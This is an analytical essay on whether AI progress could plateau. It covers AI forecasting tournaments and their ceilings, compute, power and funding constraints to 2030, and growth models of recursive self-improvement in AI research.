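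The questions in that Cup included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres and how much oil would cost. Forecasters earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning system. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, so the underlying large language models probably mattered more than elaborate additions.

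One tournament is weak evidence that AI is better than the best people. Luck matters a lot with so few questions, and the Cup doesn't necessarily attract the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Cup's horizon is also only four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over several years.

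A larger comparison has similar problems. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters, people with the best forecasting records, on its test ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, as *The copier line* explains. The AI systems may also have copied other people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. The company says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that it has invited the leading AI laboratories to a proper contest and has had no response.

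AI also seems weaker at some of the more useful kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. The institute is now using a computer strategy game, Freeciv, to test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real economy.

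Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held up so far, but only narrowly. It concerned teams of trained people with simple tools, and nobody has published a fair contest between such a team and the best AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, says that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are both already false or soon will be. That seems premature for forecasting and too broad for persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor have apparently not replied, since none of the titles in *At a glance*, their list of main essays up to August 2026, refers to either result.

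### How much better could forecasts get?

Even if AI overtakes the best forecasting teams, it may not get far ahead of them. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasting has a low ceiling. His study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for American football and 6 percent for film revenues. If thousands of people betting money can barely improve on a simple model, a more intelligent forecaster may not do much better.

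Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. In Reeves's football data, the markets' Brier scores were only 0.04 better than guessing 50 percent every time. On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professional forecasters beat the same kind of baseline by 0.13. The essay gives a 70 percent chance that AI will become far better than the best human forecasters.

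It then makes three rough estimates of the limit, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as Reeves's markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56. If it improves by as much as the best team did over earlier superforecasters, it reaches 65. A comparison with chess gives 85. If a prediction market gave an event a 50 percent chance and the event then happened, forecasters at these three levels would on average have given it 54, 56 and 62 percent.

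These numbers come from loose analogies, as the essay admits, but they show how a low ceiling on accuracy could still leave room for large practical gains. Suppose a trader can find bets that the market prices at 50 percent but that win 54 percent of the time. If she stakes 8 percent of her money on each, a typical run of 1,000 independent bets would multiply her money about 25-fold, before fees. A government that makes thousands of decisions might also benefit greatly from being right slightly more often.

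### Does a low ceiling limit intelligence?

Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares his opponents' reasoning to arguing that superintelligence won't matter because AI can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. He is right that a ceiling on one task doesn't limit what a system can do on another. A machine could prove new theorems even though its intelligence gives it little advantage at noughts and crosses.

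Low ceilings could still matter for the definition of superintelligence. No system can outperform experts at a task they already do perfectly, so if a third of all cognitive tasks were like checkers, no machine could outperform expert organisations on nearly all tasks. The evidence doesn't suggest that so many tasks are like checkers. Ceilings seem low in simple games, routine route planning and forecasts of evenly matched contests, but they are much higher in mathematics and programming, where a better solver can always take on a harder problem.

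Even where AI can't improve the quality of forecasts, it can make them cheaper and faster. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. Even if AI were never more accurate than a good team, it could still give small businesses forecasts that only large institutions can afford today.

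Physical delays also limit what intelligence can achieve without limiting intelligence itself. A machine far more intelligent than any research institute could still spend most of a drug's development waiting for patients' results. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan argues that advances in AI capability will take decades to affect society because so much has to go right in between. He could be right about this even if he is wrong about forecasting and persuasion.

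## Could resources or harder research stop progress before physics does?

Physics leaves room for machines far beyond human level, but developers could run out of resources or research ideas long before they build them. Shortages of electricity, chips and money could slow progress within this decade. The supply of ideas matters for as long as progress depends on better algorithms.

### Electricity, chips and money to 2030

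Training runs were growing about fourfold a year in 2024, when Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* appeared. Epoch's researchers estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power at sites across the United States | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
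| Chips | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data, including images and video | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Latency | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" (Epoch AI, 2024) concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

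The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise only about

$$\frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 200$$

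times, to about 6 gigawatts. American power stations generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so the country as a whole makes enough electricity. It is much harder to deliver 6 gigawatts to one place, since even the largest aluminium smelters use only about one. A developer could spread the run over several sites, or have new gas or solar plants built within three to five years. Epoch AI estimated that the power infrastructure would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips it supplies, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. A power shortage would delay the largest runs by a few years but wouldn't rule them out.

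The two main bottlenecks for chip makers were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI still expected that by 2030 they could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single training run, though its estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million.

Later figures also point to power as the tightest constraint. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of all American AI data centres at about 5 gigawatts, so this one machine would need nearly twice as much.

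Local opposition has become an obstacle too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion. Companies or governments could also slow AI down deliberately, and progress would then level off for reasons that are neither physical nor technical.

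Training runs may also be growing faster than the supply of computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives 2.6-fold for the year to November 2026. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will have to use a larger share of that capacity each year or run for longer. Their share could rise, because only about a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. But most of the rest went into experiments, and cutting those would slow the search for better algorithms.

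Money will probably set a firmer limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies are already investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Genewein and colleagues report that spending grew 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. If the leading supercomputer costs $200 billion in 2030 and spending keeps growing at that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's current annual output, in less than seven years. Growth in spending therefore has to slow by the mid-2030s, unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster. It could slow sooner, because AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on revenue. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still finds that growth will probably continue until 2030, but lists a change in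 investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

If training runs stopped growing but algorithms kept improving, progress would slow to roughly half its recent pace, as estimated earlier. It could slow much further if algorithms stopped improving too.

### How much room is left in total?

Forethought, whose estimate of the energy limit for chips came up earlier, also estimated how much further effective compute could grow through better software and greater chip production:

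| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Better chips | about 6 | The Landauer limit |
| More chips, powered on Earth | about 5 | Solar power on Earth |
| More chips, powered from space | about 9 more | The whole output of the Sun |

Software and chips together would allow growth of about 18 orders of magnitude. More production on Earth would raise the total to 23, and using all of the Sun's energy to 32.

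The figure for production on Earth is the product of two factors. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote in 2025, and it supposed that this share could rise 100-fold. It also supposed that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. The solar assumption is very generous, because humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. With a hundredth of the assumed solar power, production could grow about 3,000-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude.

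The software figure is the largest and least certain of those that apply on Earth. Forethought assumed that a brain does $10^{24}$ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, which matches Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP a second over about 30 years. It also assumed that GPT-6 would take $10^{29}$ FLOP to train, because it expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 to be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in the finished model were as useful as one in a brain, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, so matching the efficiency of human learning would reduce training computation by five orders of magnitude.

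Software could also learn more efficiently than people do. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search, within the limits of biology. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden (2025) that these factors add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15.

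The assumption about GPT-6 now looks too high. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, three and a half years after GPT-4. At fourfold growth a year, a model released then would have taken about

$$2 \times 10^{25} \times 4^{3.5} \approx 3 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

to train, about a fortieth of what Forethought assumed. The true figure could be quite different, since there is little public data on training computation after 2024. But if it is close, the gap between GPT-6 and a human learner is about 3.5 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and the midpoint for software falls from 12 to between 10 and 11. GPT-6 Astra also knows far more than any one person, so part of its extra computation paid for extra learning, which makes the gap smaller still.

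This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how far software could surpass human learning. The range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude spans a factor of a million, and nobody has a way to measure the true value.

A trillionfold increase in effective compute, or twelve orders of magnitude, doesn't make a system a trillion times as intelligent. Ho and colleagues' figures imply a gain of about 9 points on Epoch's index for each tenfold increase in training computation, and Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 15. At those rates, ten orders of magnitude from software would add 90 to 150 points, about two to four times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. This assumes the relationship holds far beyond any existing data. Even so, a software ceiling this far away would leave room for systems well beyond today's.

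### Do ideas get harder to find?

Developers can use this room only as fast as research allows, and research tends to get harder. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in several industries. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend called Moore's law, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. The economists found similar patterns in agriculture and medicine.

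The philosopher David Thorstad used these findings in 2024 to argue that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves rapidly into superintelligence. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a self-improving system's progress should slow. He adds that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, that physical resources are limited, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. He considers an intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have given.

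Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't necessarily slow progress. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors. This ratio is the return to research, $r$. In the American economy overall, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.5 doublings, while productivity has doubled about twice at most, so $r$ is below a half. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the return to research was much higher for chips.

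### If AI supplies the researchers

Until now, more research effort has mostly meant more people, who take decades to raise and train. AI could supply researchers much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and that an AI system writes about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of

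$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^5} = 20 \text{ million}$$

researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the tokens per task are uncertain by a factor of ten. Leading AI companies employ only thousands. The calculation assumes that systems as capable as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's, which may be optimistic.

Chan and colleagues then use a standard growth model to compare the growing supply of researchers with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the research effort:

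$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^\lambda$$

The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. If AI does all the research, and better software lets proportionally more AI researchers run on the same chips, then $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if it is smaller, each improvement makes the next one take longer. The return to research is $r = \lambda/\beta$, so the threshold is $r = 1$.

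The table shows how long $A$ would take to increase 512-fold, or double nine times, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues estimate that this is roughly the current pace. The first case uses their central values, $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. The second lowers $\lambda$ to 0.81 and keeps $\beta$ the same. In the last case, AI does none of the research and the number of human researchers stays fixed.

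| | Full automation, $r = 1.39$ | Full automation, $r = 0.80$ | No automation, fixed staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 8 months | 6 years |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 14 months | 100 years |
| All nine | 17 months | 6 years | 200 years |

With $r$ at 1.39, progress is about ten times as fast at the end of the 17 months as at the start. With $r$ at 0.80, progress slows but never stops, and a 512-fold improvement in six years would still be very large. Only the case without automation looks like a plateau. Its first five doublings would take 12 years and add about 21 points to Epoch's index, at 14 points for each tenfold gain in effective compute. The best models currently gain that much in a year and a half.

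Reaching human level may therefore matter more for the supply of ideas than for any of the physical limits. If AI systems fall short of expert researchers, people remain the bottleneck, and progress could flatten once companies stop hiring more researchers and buying more chips. If AI systems can replace expert researchers, every improvement in software can increase the number of systems doing research. AI will probably take over the work gradually, so progress would fall somewhere between these cases.

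Nobody knows whether $r$ is above 1. Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 percent ranges are wide, and two of the three include values as low as 0.80. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress. Economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the same $r$, a tenfold increase in pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

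The growth model can't hold indefinitely when $r$ is above 1, because $A$ would become infinite in a finite time (about 19 months in the first case). Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ must eventually fall below 1, because software will approach computational and physical limits. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) describes a constraint that could slow growth sooner. Developers have to build each generation of AI before it can help build the next, so growth can approach infinity only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. The ninth doubling in the first case takes two weeks, but a major training run can now take three months or more. Developers could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model, but they couldn't reduce it to zero.

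Ord also points out that when $A$ measures how efficiently AI systems run, the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. It shows how quickly the number of AI researchers could grow, but not whether any would be more capable than the best human researcher. He considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

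### What could break the loop

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments can miss effects that appear only in large models, but researchers already predict some results of large runs from very small ones.

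The estimates of $r$ also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some algorithms help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is plenty of training computation and relatively small gains when there is little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

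where $C$ is capability and $T$ is training computation. If $T$ stays fixed, better algorithms help only until $A$ equals $T$, and capability then stops at $T^2$. In this case a shortage of chips would produce a real plateau, however many researchers there were. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected ever larger computers to run them on. If computers stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the ones they had.

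AI might also speed up only part of the research, in which case the rest would limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with new model designs, which need expensive training runs to test. Progress could therefore speed up, then slow once AI has used up the easy improvements. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is strongest here, because extra researchers don't help if they can't work on the parts that still limit progress.

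Scarce data and slow experiments probably limit AI research less than they limit fields such as biology, because AI agents can quickly test a change to a training program.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The second is how much one more point on Epoch's index raises research productivity. The third is how many points the index gains when effective compute grows, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold increase. Progress accelerates on its own if the product is greater than 1, so one more point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

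They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers said in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive, while early 2025 studies had found no clear benefit. The company's models gained about 16 points over roughly the same period, and

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

The product of the three quantities is therefore about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

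This result is very uncertain and could be wrong in either direction. The engineers probably overestimated their productivity, which would make the feedback weaker. Using the 9 points per tenfold increase implied by Ho and colleagues would also raise the threshold from 15 percent to about 25 percent. But the calculation spreads the gain evenly over 16 points. If nearly all of it came with the last nine points, the feedback would already have reached the 15 percent threshold. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

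Other evidence from 2026 shows AI doing more of the research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research judgment in which Claude Mythos Preview chose better next steps than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. They also report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for internal coding rose 100-fold over six months. These figures show that companies find AI useful, but they don't measure how much it speeds up research.

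The supply of AI workers has grown more slowly than some forecasts assumed. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, mentioned earlier, was that the number of AI copies could grow 25-fold a year. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and two months after Anthropic's statement METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.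 Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check METR's result.

Even if the pace has doubled, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive would double the pace only once. For the pace to keep rising, each new model has to increase research productivity enough to overcome the extra difficulty of the next step.

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, with co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback hasn't reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They think AI could automate all AI research within a few years, partly because METR's time horizons would reach several months by mid-2028 if they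 kept doubling about every three months. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and their case for preparing now depends as much on the stakes as on the odds.

After the METR report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, said the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to come in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that a system will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also thought some people were overreacting, since much of what METR found was already apparent from the companies' own statements.

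That same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam pointed to evidence in the other direction in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tests like METR's favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real research is messier. He found that the length of the research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* forecast or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The record covers only four months at one company, but it comes from real work instead of tests.

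METR and Naam could both be right, because METR measured progress at Anthropic by scores on well-specified tests. Cunningham and colleagues think the first acceleration is likely to be narrow in this way. AI could rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, while abilities that depend on scarce data or slow feedback improve at the old pace. The research loop could then keep accelerating without producing a superintelligence, because it would depend only on the skills that help build the next model.
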